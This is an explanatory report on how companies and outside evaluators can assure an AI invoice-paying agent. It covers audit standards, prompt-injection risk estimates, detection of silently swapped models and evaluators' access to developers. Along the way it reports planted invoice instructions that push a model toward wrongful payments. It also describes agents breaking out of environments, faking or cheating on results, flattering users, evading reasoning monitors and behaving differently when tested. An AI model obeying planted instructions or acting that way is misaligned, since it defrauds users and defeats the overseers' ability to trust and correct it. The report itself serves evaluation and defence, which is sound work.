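SOC 2 reports, which cover matters such as security, offer the same choice. The audited company's management may choose the method, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022). The wholesaler would learn more from the inclusive method, but the model developer would have to give the auditor access. A small customer can't insist on that, so a carve-out is more likely. If every company in the chain leaves out its supplier, all the reports can be accurate even though nobody has tested whether the model obeys instructions written on invoices.

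ISAE 3402 also deals with controls left to the customer. Suppose the invoice agent is safe only if the wholesaler keeps its ledger accurate and has a competent person approve large payments. The auditor's report must identify these controls, state that the auditor hasn't evaluated them, and warn that the service can meet its objectives only if they work too. A model report could include a similar warning about the harness.

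AI evaluators can't rely on sampling the way auditors can. An auditor can check whether staff approved large payments by sampling the year's records. Attackers, however, choose what to put on next year's invoices, so this year's attacks aren't a representative sample of next year's attacks. Evaluators could still adopt the standard's rule that a sampled item counts as a failure if the auditor can't test it by any suitable procedure. Under that rule, an AI test run that ended early because of a spending limit wouldn't count as evidence of safety.

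Model developers already have SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes these as useful evidence for particular technical claims, but finds little evidence that outside assurance covers the developers' wider safety controls.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) go further, telling auditors to collect any existing SOC 2 and ISO reports and check whether a sample of models underwent adversarial testing before release. Auditors should also check that the documentation gives each model's limitations and intended uses. These checks would give the software company better evidence that the developer tested its model, but the company would still need the test results.

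### Certified chips and the software on them

Smart cards, such as bank cards, offer the closest comparison. One company often makes the chip and another writes the software, while the customer needs confidence in the finished card. Under Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators can reuse the chip's results when they assess the card. Common Criteria's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2012) sets out the procedure:

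1. An evaluator tests the chip, and a certification body certifies it. The evaluator also writes a technical report for reuse, describing the attacks it considered and how well the chip resisted them.
2. The software developer receives the chip's security specification and user guidance. The guidance may require the software to activate or configure some of the chip's protections.
3. The card's evaluator checks that the software developer followed the guidance and that the card contains the evaluated versions of both parts.
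4. The card's evaluator doesn't repeat the chip's functional tests, but it tests the card as a whole and tries to break into it.

The evaluator therefore saves work without assuming that two secure parts make a secure card. A software developer that departs from the guidance must explain why the card is still secure. The evaluator can also ask for "open samples", chips that can run the evaluator's own test software, to separate the chip's weaknesses from those of the software. Running the same attacks on the bare model and the finished invoice agent would similarly help separate the model's weaknesses from those of the rest of the agent.

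The rules also protect confidential information. The technical report with the attack details goes only to the card's evaluator and certification body, not to the software developer. The b3 researchers could likewise give the attacks they withheld, in confidence, to an outside evaluator of the invoice agent, who could run them and tell the software company which ones worked. The STREAM standard similarly recommends that developers give sensitive biological and chemical details to an independent third party and publish a statement from it.

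The current rules, set out in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), allow the technical report to be reused for at most 18 months. The certification body can demand a reassessment sooner if attack methods change significantly. The chip also normally needs an assurance level at least as high as the one sought for the card. Composite evaluation is also part of the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, whose reference documents include ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024).

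Eighteen months would be far too long for a model. Gomez and colleagues report that developers release major models about every 110 days, so five could appear in that time. They also expect assurance about a model to lose value faster than assurance about the surrounding systems, because attack methods change quickly.

A chip's evaluator can also use shared documents on attack methods and how to rate them, but researchers have no agreed way to compare model safeguards. An agent's evaluator can't safely skip retesting the model's basic behaviour, because a new harness can change it. The invoice agent's evaluator could reuse the model developer's attacks but would need to measure their success rate again.

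### What 200 planted instructions could do

Suppose a planted instruction makes the model ask for a wrongful payment 1% of the time, and 200 such instructions reach the invoice agent in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model resists all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that it asks for at least one wrongful payment is therefore:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

On average, it requests two. Whether the wholesaler loses money depends on the checks that follow. The table assumes that the person who approves payments above €5,000 catches nine out of ten wrongful ones. In the last row, the payment tool also blocks 19 out of 20 payments to accounts that aren't in the ledger. All the figures are invented.

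| Controls | Amount attackers ask for | Model asks at least once | Bank pays at least once | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €20,000 | 87% | 87% | €40,000 |
| Approval above €5,000 | €20,000 | 87% | 18% | €4,000 |
| Approval above €5,000 | €4,900 | 87% | 87% | €9,800 |
| Approval and account check | €4,900 | 87% | 10% | €490 |

The controls don't change the 87%, because they act only after the model has issued a payment request. Human approval cuts the average loss from €40,000 to €4,000 as long as the attackers ask for large sums. Once they learn the approval limit, they can ask for €4,900 and avoid the approver. The limit still caps the loss from each payment, but checking the account number does more to prevent the payments.

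The model's rate still matters, because halving it to 0.5% would halve the average loss in every row. But the chance of at least one wrongful request would fall only to 63%.

The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose one supplier sends the same text 200 times and the model always responds to it the same way. The chance of any success is 1%, but if one attempt succeeds, all 200 do. The average is still two successes, but because all 200 can succeed together, the wholesaler needs a limit on total payments to new accounts as well as on each payment. Barrett and colleagues recommend listing such simplifications and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision.

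A report that gives only a 1% success rate leaves out how uncertain that rate is. If it comes from 3 successes in 300 attempts, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. Over 200 planted instructions, the chance of at least one wrongful request could therefore be from 49% to more than 99%. Even with no successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, which would make that chance 87%.

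Tests alone can't easily show that the model is safe enough to use without the other controls. For a 1% chance of any wrongful request in 200 attempts, the model would have to make such a request in only about one in 20,000 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need roughly 60,000 attempts without a single successful attack, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested. The software company would do better to work on a payment tool that refuses unknown accounts.

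### What carries over to the invoice agent

The software company can use some findings from a model report directly, but others only as a starting point for its own tests. It has to examine its own controls no matter what the report contains.

| Subject | What carries over from the model report | What the software company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | A very poor result, as a reason to reject the model | Test the remaining candidates in its own harness |
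| Missing abilities | A warning that, for example, the model miscounts days | Count payment deadlines in ordinary code and test the code |
| Planted instructions | The rate of 3 in 300, as a first estimate if the conditions match | Measure the rate again in the finished agent |
| Attacks | The test cases, or confidential access for an outside evaluator | Add other languages, scanned invoices and attackers who adapt |
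| Conditions of the test | A checklist of the version, filters, settings and labels | Show that the product meets each condition, or repeat the test |
| Payment controls | Nothing | Try to get wrongful payments past the limit and account check |
| Genuine invoices | General evidence that the model can read invoices | Count how many the finished agent pays correctly |
| Customer's duties | Any conditions that depend on the customer | Tell the wholesaler what it has to check and approve |

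The software company would then have to write a similar document for the wholesaler, with its own results and conditions. If the software company tested the agent with one mailbox and a €5,000 approval limit, the wholesaler could rely on the results only while it kept that setup. If the wholesaler raised the limit to €20,000, each payment made without human approval could be four times as large, even though the model would be no easier to fool.

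## How can anyone tell that the evaluated model is the one in use?

A result such as 3 successful attacks in 300 attempts on version 3.1 of a model helps the maker of the invoice agent only while version 3.1 answers the agent's calls. The maker can't see which model wrote a reply.

### How a model changes under the same name

Sometimes a provider starts serving a different model under the same name. In January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts models, redirected calls for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the switch from the outputs alone, as they report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, and the company's public changelog also mentions it.

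A host can also keep the model but compress its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, to save memory and computation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Eleven produced measurably different text, and some differed more from the original than a different model would have.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways for a provider to save money: sending some requests to a cheaper model, allowing less reasoning, cutting off earlier text, changing the hidden instructions or reusing an old answer to a similar request. Some changes are made openly or for reasons other than saving money. HubSpot's platform openly selects among OpenAI's models automatically, and a developer may tighten its filters after an attack.

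The software company can also change the model itself by training it further, for example on old invoices. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on code and then detected a difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. Further training for one task can therefore change how a model behaves on others, possibly including how it responds to planted instructions.

Changes seem to be common, at least among hosts of downloadable models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved downloadable models, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Their method can't distinguish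 new weights from new hardware or software, so 37 is not a count of substituted models.

### Three changes that users noticed

In April 2025, the name GPT-4o referred to three different configurations in ChatGPT in less than a week. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

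OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The account concerns ChatGPT and doesn't show that the update affected product developers who paid to use a fixed version of GPT-4o.

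Anthropic's case also involved rented models, and the serving software caused the problems. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other bugs corrupted word choice, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

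Misrouting varied widely by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would have learned almost nothing about what Anthropic's direct customers were getting.

Agents are more exposed to such errors than chatbots because they make several calls for each task. If each of the invoice agent's five calls had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, 58% of invoices would involve at least one misrouted call. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so the error would have affected fewer invoices but more of the calls for each affected invoice.

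In March and April 2026 the change was in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse, and also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
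- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users noticed the problem well before Anthropic could explain it. According to Fortune (2026), several cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic says the API through which it sells access to its models was unaffected. If so, an evaluator who tested only the model through the API would have found nothing wrong, while a company that had built its agent on the SDK might have been selling a worse product.

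The figures in all three cases come from the companies that made the mistakes. The accounts are still fairly good evidence that a developer's own tests can miss a change that customers notice, since neither company had an obvious reason to invent that failure.

### What the remedies can show

| Remedy | What a good result shows | Does the model developer have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions and change notices | The developer has promised not to change the model unannounced | Yes |
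| Comparing replies with a reference copy | The replies look like those of the named model | No, but the evaluator needs the weights |
| Comparing replies with earlier ones | The replies look like those from the day of the evaluation | No |
| Tests inside attested hardware | The tested weights are the ones answering | Yes |
| Signed records of calls | Nobody has altered the record since somebody signed it | Not if a separate gateway signs |
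| Cryptographic proofs | Most of the computation matches the model the provider committed to | Yes |

The easiest method is to fix the version: the software company names a dated version in every call, and the developer promises not to change it. Willison recalled in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, during the 2025 problems, that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. But an upgrade to the serving software made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours, with no new version number to warn customers.

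A contract can cover more than the weights. Kostakis Bouzoukas, writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, recommends that companies get advance notice of changes, a chance to test them first, a way to roll them back and access to logs. Within one business day of a significant change, the company should be able to determine what changed, who was affected and which controls worked.

Staying on a fixed version also carries a safety risk. If the developer trains a new version to resist a newly discovered attack, a company that keeps the old one remains vulnerable to that attack, even though its evaluation is still valid.

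### Comparing replies

An outsider can test whether an endpoint serves the named model without asking the provider for anything. The difficulty is that honest hosts also differ from one another. They choose different temperatures (settings for how random the model's choice of words is), penalise repetition or add instructions of their own. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for these differences:

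1. The evaluator sends 200 prompts to the endpoint and collects one reply to each.
2. It runs its own copy of the named model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. The score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of the probability the copy gave it), Hₜ is the surprise to expect at that point, and σₜ² is its variance.
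3. It picks the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to as near zero as possible. This removes shifts that affect all the replies together, as a host's settings tend to.
4. It counts the replies that still score above 3. If the count exceeds a threshold, it flags the endpoint.

To set each threshold, the researchers ran their own copy of the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, they found the count it would exceed in at most 5% of tests, then used the highest of these counts as the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 replies out of 200.

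The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, and well below 1% on most of them. To measure detection, they simulated dishonest endpoints by mixing real replies from a substitute model with replies from their own copy of the claimed model. The table shows how often the test caught an endpoint that used the substitute for one request in ten.

| Named model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
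|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The same previous release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a sibling | 89% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting a model from a different family but unreliable at detecting an older release of the same model. This gap is serious for the invoice agent because the older release may be much easier to fool. Endpoints that used heavily compressed weights also passed when the replies were short. An endpoint that added its own hidden instructions failed 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones, so a failed test doesn't show which kind of change took place.

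Each test cost less than $0.16 in charges and used two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). An evaluator could afford to run it every week, but at the worst endpoint's false-alarm rate, that would produce between three and four false alarms a year. The evaluator would therefore need to test again after an alarm before accusing the host.

The larger obstacle is that the evaluator needs the model's weights, which the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release. For a closed model, the evaluator can instead save a set of replies on the day of the evaluation and compare later replies with those. This comparison can show whether the model has changed since the evaluation, which is what the software company most needs to know, though it can't show that the developer served the right model in the first place.

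Gao and colleagues' test can check this by comparing a set of replies from the evaluated model with a set from the model in use. It measures whether replies match others in their own set, token by token, more often than they match replies in the other set. With about 250 replies in each set and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, for less than $1. But Mei and colleagues found that an adapted version never detected substitution when it affected one request in ten, once they allowed for legitimate differences between hosts.

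Continuous checks have to be cheaper. The 2025 monitoring project sent only the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for possible first tokens. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned these probabilities.

The same group's 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts where the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change in the model can make it favor one of them. A model split evenly between two words will give the same word three times in a row in a quarter of cases (2 × ½³), so the researchers average the results over five prompts. They found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

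*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could try to recognise test prompts and use the right model only for those. A one-letter prompt sent every hour is easy to recognise, so the software company would do better to use prompts that look like its normal traffic, such as invoices.

Agents also depend on settings, and such tests may not distinguish a change in settings from a change of model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged a completely different model 78% of the time, the same model with a different reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. Someone looking for fraud would consider the reasoning-effort flags false alarms, but a product developer would find them useful, as the effect of lower reasoning effort on Claude Code shows.

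### Tests inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect an evaluation with later use:

1. The chip loads a published program and signs a statement identifying it. The model developer and the evaluator both check the signature.
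2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted tests. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. The program runs the tests. The chip signs a record that ties the result to hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the model and the tests, and the record goes into a public log.
4. When customers use the model later, the chip checks that its hash matches the one in the log and refuses to run it otherwise. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the model and its test result.

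This is much stronger evidence than similar-looking replies, because a substitute with different weights would have a different hash. But the prototype, which ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an unprotected GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the sealed area. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times. The attestation itself adds little delay, taking about 1.2 seconds across a processor and a GPU in *EnclaveX* (2026).

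Customers have to trust the chip's maker, and the developer has to take part and have the right chips. Song points out that this approach doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic serves Claude on both, as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. A matching hash also wouldn't have prevented the 2025 problems. If the developer approves a faulty version of the serving software, the chip will accurately attest that the faulty version is running.

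### Signed records and proofs

Signing a record of each call takes fewer resources but provides less evidence. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway, which is a program that sits between the customer and the model developer. The gateway runs in attested hardware and signs a record when each call ends. In a trial with 30 live calls recorded as going to GPT-5.5, the security checks added about nine milliseconds per session.

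If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, such records could show what the software company sent, what came back and which model name the developer reported, but they can't show that the name was true. Song makes the same objection to receipts signed by the provider, because the provider is the party whose honesty is in doubt. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by who could have altered it, and warn that even an unaltered record may cover only part of what happened.

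Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust either the provider or the chip maker. In Song's system, the provider publishes a commitment to its model without revealing the weights, then proves that a reply came from a computation consistent with that commitment. An ordinary computer can check the proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a much faster method, which takes 98.6 milliseconds per proof but doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct.

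For now, the software company can realistically pin the model version, save replies for comparison and keep its own records of calls. Attestation and proofs would give it better evidence, but only if the model developer offered them.

### When to test again

Changes come too often to retest everything after each one, though that would be safest in principle. Claude Code had six changes in 47 days, counting the three reversals and fixes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each combining many smaller adjustments. DailyBench, a volunteer-scale project, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost, which was only $5 a day.

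Safety tests need many more attempts when failures are rare. Suppose an update might have doubled the rate of wrongful payment requests from 1% to 2%. An evaluator would need about 2,300 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each combination of three languages and two file formats separately would take almost 14,000 attempts per version.

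The software company therefore needs to match the test to the change. For the invoice agent, a reasonable plan might be:

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version or redirects the name | Rerun the attacks and the genuine invoices in the finished agent before switching, if possible |
| The software company trains the model further | Do the same, and retest the model alone |
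| The host, compression or reasoning effort changes | Compare replies with the saved ones and run a short safety test |
| The harness's instructions, tools or memory change | Retest the agent; results for the model alone still stand |
| A comparison of replies raises an alarm | Repeat it with new prompts, then run the short safety test |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | Try it on the agent, even though the product hasn't changed |
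| Customers complain or a wrongful payment occurs | Reproduce the failure from the records before deciding what to retest |
| The wholesaler raises its approval limit | Recalculate the possible loss; the model needs no new test |

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. A smaller company could start with a short test of, say, 100 planted instructions and run the full evaluation only if four or more succeed. If the true success rate is still 1%, this will happen by chance about 2% of the time. The probability is 99% if the rate has jumped to 10%, but only 14% if it has doubled to 2%. The company would therefore still need a full evaluation from time to time, even if every short test has passed.

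## What access and time do outside evaluators need?

Either the software company or an outside evaluator can do nearly all of this retesting through the network interface. But only the model developer can provide what an evaluator needs to learn why a model responds as it does, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

### What each kind of access can answer

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Most audits at the time relied on black-box access, in which the evaluator sends text to a system and sees only what comes back. Casper and colleagues argued that evaluators who can also examine a model's weights can attack it more effectively, study how it works and train it further. They also argued that knowing how the developer built and tested the model would help evaluators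 choose better tests.

The table gives one question for each kind of access that an evaluator couldn't answer with less.

| Access | Question | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How often does the service, as sold, ask for a payment to a planted account? | The developer's documents cover only the cases it tried |
| The model without safeguards | Would the model resist if the filter missed the planted line? | With the filter on, a blocked attack can look like one the model resisted |
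| Fine-tuning (training the model a little further) | Does the model lack an ability, or does it just not use it? | A model may hold back however the evaluator words the request |
| Weights and activations (the numbers it computes while reading) | Does the model register that it is in a test when it writes nothing about it? | Its replies and written reasoning may leave this out |
| Training records, internal transcripts and staff | Did training reward the behaviour, and has it already happened inside the company? | The finished model doesn't show how it came to behave as it does |

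An evaluator without any of this can only read what the developer has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and they call the result relatively lightweight. A reviewer working this way can find weak reasoning but not incidents that the report leaves out.

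When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, fine-tuning helps the evaluator tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it but didn't use it. If a few hundred training examples bring out the ability, the model probably already had it. The evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers and let the evaluator test the fine-tuned model.

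Staff can provide information missing from the records. For example, a log can show that OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert, but only those staff can explain what they thought the alert meant.

More access isn't always better. An evaluator with the weights but not the developer's filters can't measure the service the software company buys. For the invoice agent, the first two rows of the table matter most, and the others help show how much to trust the results.

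### What developers allow now

Anthropic has given METR the most access of any outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

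Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which has the highest of three tiers the company is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, which is for narrowly scoped investigations. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider wider access afterwards.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The most detailed terms are those of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. Apollo will assess four claims:

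- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, along with researchers who can explain them. Another assessor, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models.

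That access goes well beyond a customer's, but OpenAI decides much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Transluce, one of the three assessors along with Apollo and METR, has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. An evaluator can work within such limits if it reports what it asked for and didn't get. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

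METR has reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report with very different access. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version and extensive other data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different risks, comparing them doesn't show how much of this partial disagreement came from the additional data. A reader who saw only "reviewed by METR" beside both sections would not know that the reviewers had very different evidence.

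### METR's proposal for a fuller assessment

In October 2026 METR proposed an "alignment assessment" to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR would ideally like outside experimenters to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying a similar question, including training code and the company's simulation tools, Mother Jones reports. According to Reuters, METR also asked that month for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's current assessment at the company is narrower than the proposal.

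A developer's records may contain few cases of serious misbehaviour either because its agents behaved well or because its monitors missed what they did. An evaluator therefore needs extensive access to survey the known cases and estimate how many more could be missing from the records. Transcripts from training, testing and internal use help with the survey. To estimate the missing cases, the evaluator has to try to get misbehaviour past the monitors, rerun models under new conditions and ask staff what they chose not to record.

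METR had already asked for part of this in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

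METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot of such an assessment, drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running outside the company's control), but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

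Findings of this kind soon go out of date. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool monitors. METR reports that in October one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. By November OpenAI had reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. These later results don't show that METR was wrong in June, because both the models and the attacks on the monitors had changed.

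The amount of material is a practical obstacle. If each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned contained 10,000 tokens (an invented figure), a model would have to process 4.8 trillion tokens to read them all. That is about 60 million tokens a minute for eight weeks, or almost 480 million a minute for one week. An ordinary customer account isn't meant for that volume, so an evaluator needs an allowance of computing power as well as permission to read the transcripts.

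Evaluators need people who understand the results, however much processing power they have. METR's investigators had so much material on the Hugging Face incident that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

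### How much time an evaluation takes

Recent investigations have lasted from a few days to several months.

| Work | Evaluators | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Anthropic's agent monitoring, published March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | Several new vulnerabilities |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI | 3 | Six days on site | A partial account of what the agents did and why |
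| Attacks on OpenAI's agent monitoring, published October 2026 | 2 | Three weeks | A number of new vulnerabilities |
| Study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic | 4 | 11 weeks | Progress roughly twice as fast as in earlier years |
| Apollo's assessment of subversion at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | Two reports planned |

Three weeks seems to be enough for one or two skilled people to find weaknesses in a monitoring system. Showing that no serious weakness remains would take much longer, if it is possible at all.

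The longest reviews can't keep up with releases. At the 110-day pace that Gomez and colleagues report, OpenAI may well have released another major model by the time Apollo finishes. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. A long review is therefore better suited to assessing how a company trains and monitors its models, which changes more slowly than the models do. The maker of the invoice agent needs a shorter test of each new version to decide whether to move to it.

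But a test can be too short. A computer can run a few thousand attacks quickly, but skilled people need longer to write realistic ones and check the results. Suppose an evaluator can prepare and check ten different planted invoices a day. If none of the 40 invoices tested in four working days fooled the model, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). If none of 200 did in 20 working days, that limit would fall to 1.5%. Repeating the original 40 invoices would give less assurance, because a model tends to respond to the same trap in the same way.

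Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum terms. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. An evaluator can cite a published minimum when a developer offers only a few days shortly before a release. The minimum also helps the software company, which can't judge from a system card whether an outside test was thorough. The company could judge better if the card listed how many days the evaluator worked, what kind of access it had and which requests the developer refused than it could from the evaluator's name alone.

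### Models that recognise tests

Even a long test may mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the older model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing that it was.

Suppose a model requests a wrongful payment in 1% of test cases, but it recognises 80% of the cases as tests and resists every attack in them. All its failures then come from the other 20%, where its failure rate is 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%, so the wholesaler would face five times the reported risk.

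Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it recognizes that it is being observed. Part of the explanation may be what the model infers about the test's purpose. A model that takes an obstacle for a puzzle may try to get around it, much as the agents in ExploitGym kept attacking because they misunderstood the scoring.

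Models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use. That supports using tests to compare models, even if the rates measured in the tests are inaccurate. But this is OpenAI's own study, and outside evaluators would need transcripts from real use to repeat it.

Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating. METR tried to estimate how long a coding task can take a human before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, its usual method, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those runs out made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR considered none of the figures robust. More access would not have fixed the estimate, because METR could already see the cheating and needed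 tasks that were harder to cheat on.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on whether the tests would have caught a bad model, as Redwood Research argues. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous tendency, and *r* the chance that the tests would reveal it. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

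With *p* at 10%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1% if *r* is 90%, but only to about 8% if *r* is 20%. Redwood Research adds that *r* is high only if the model cannot evade the tests and training has not hidden the bad behaviour without removing it. An evaluator needs the training records to check whether the developer trained against the behaviour under test.

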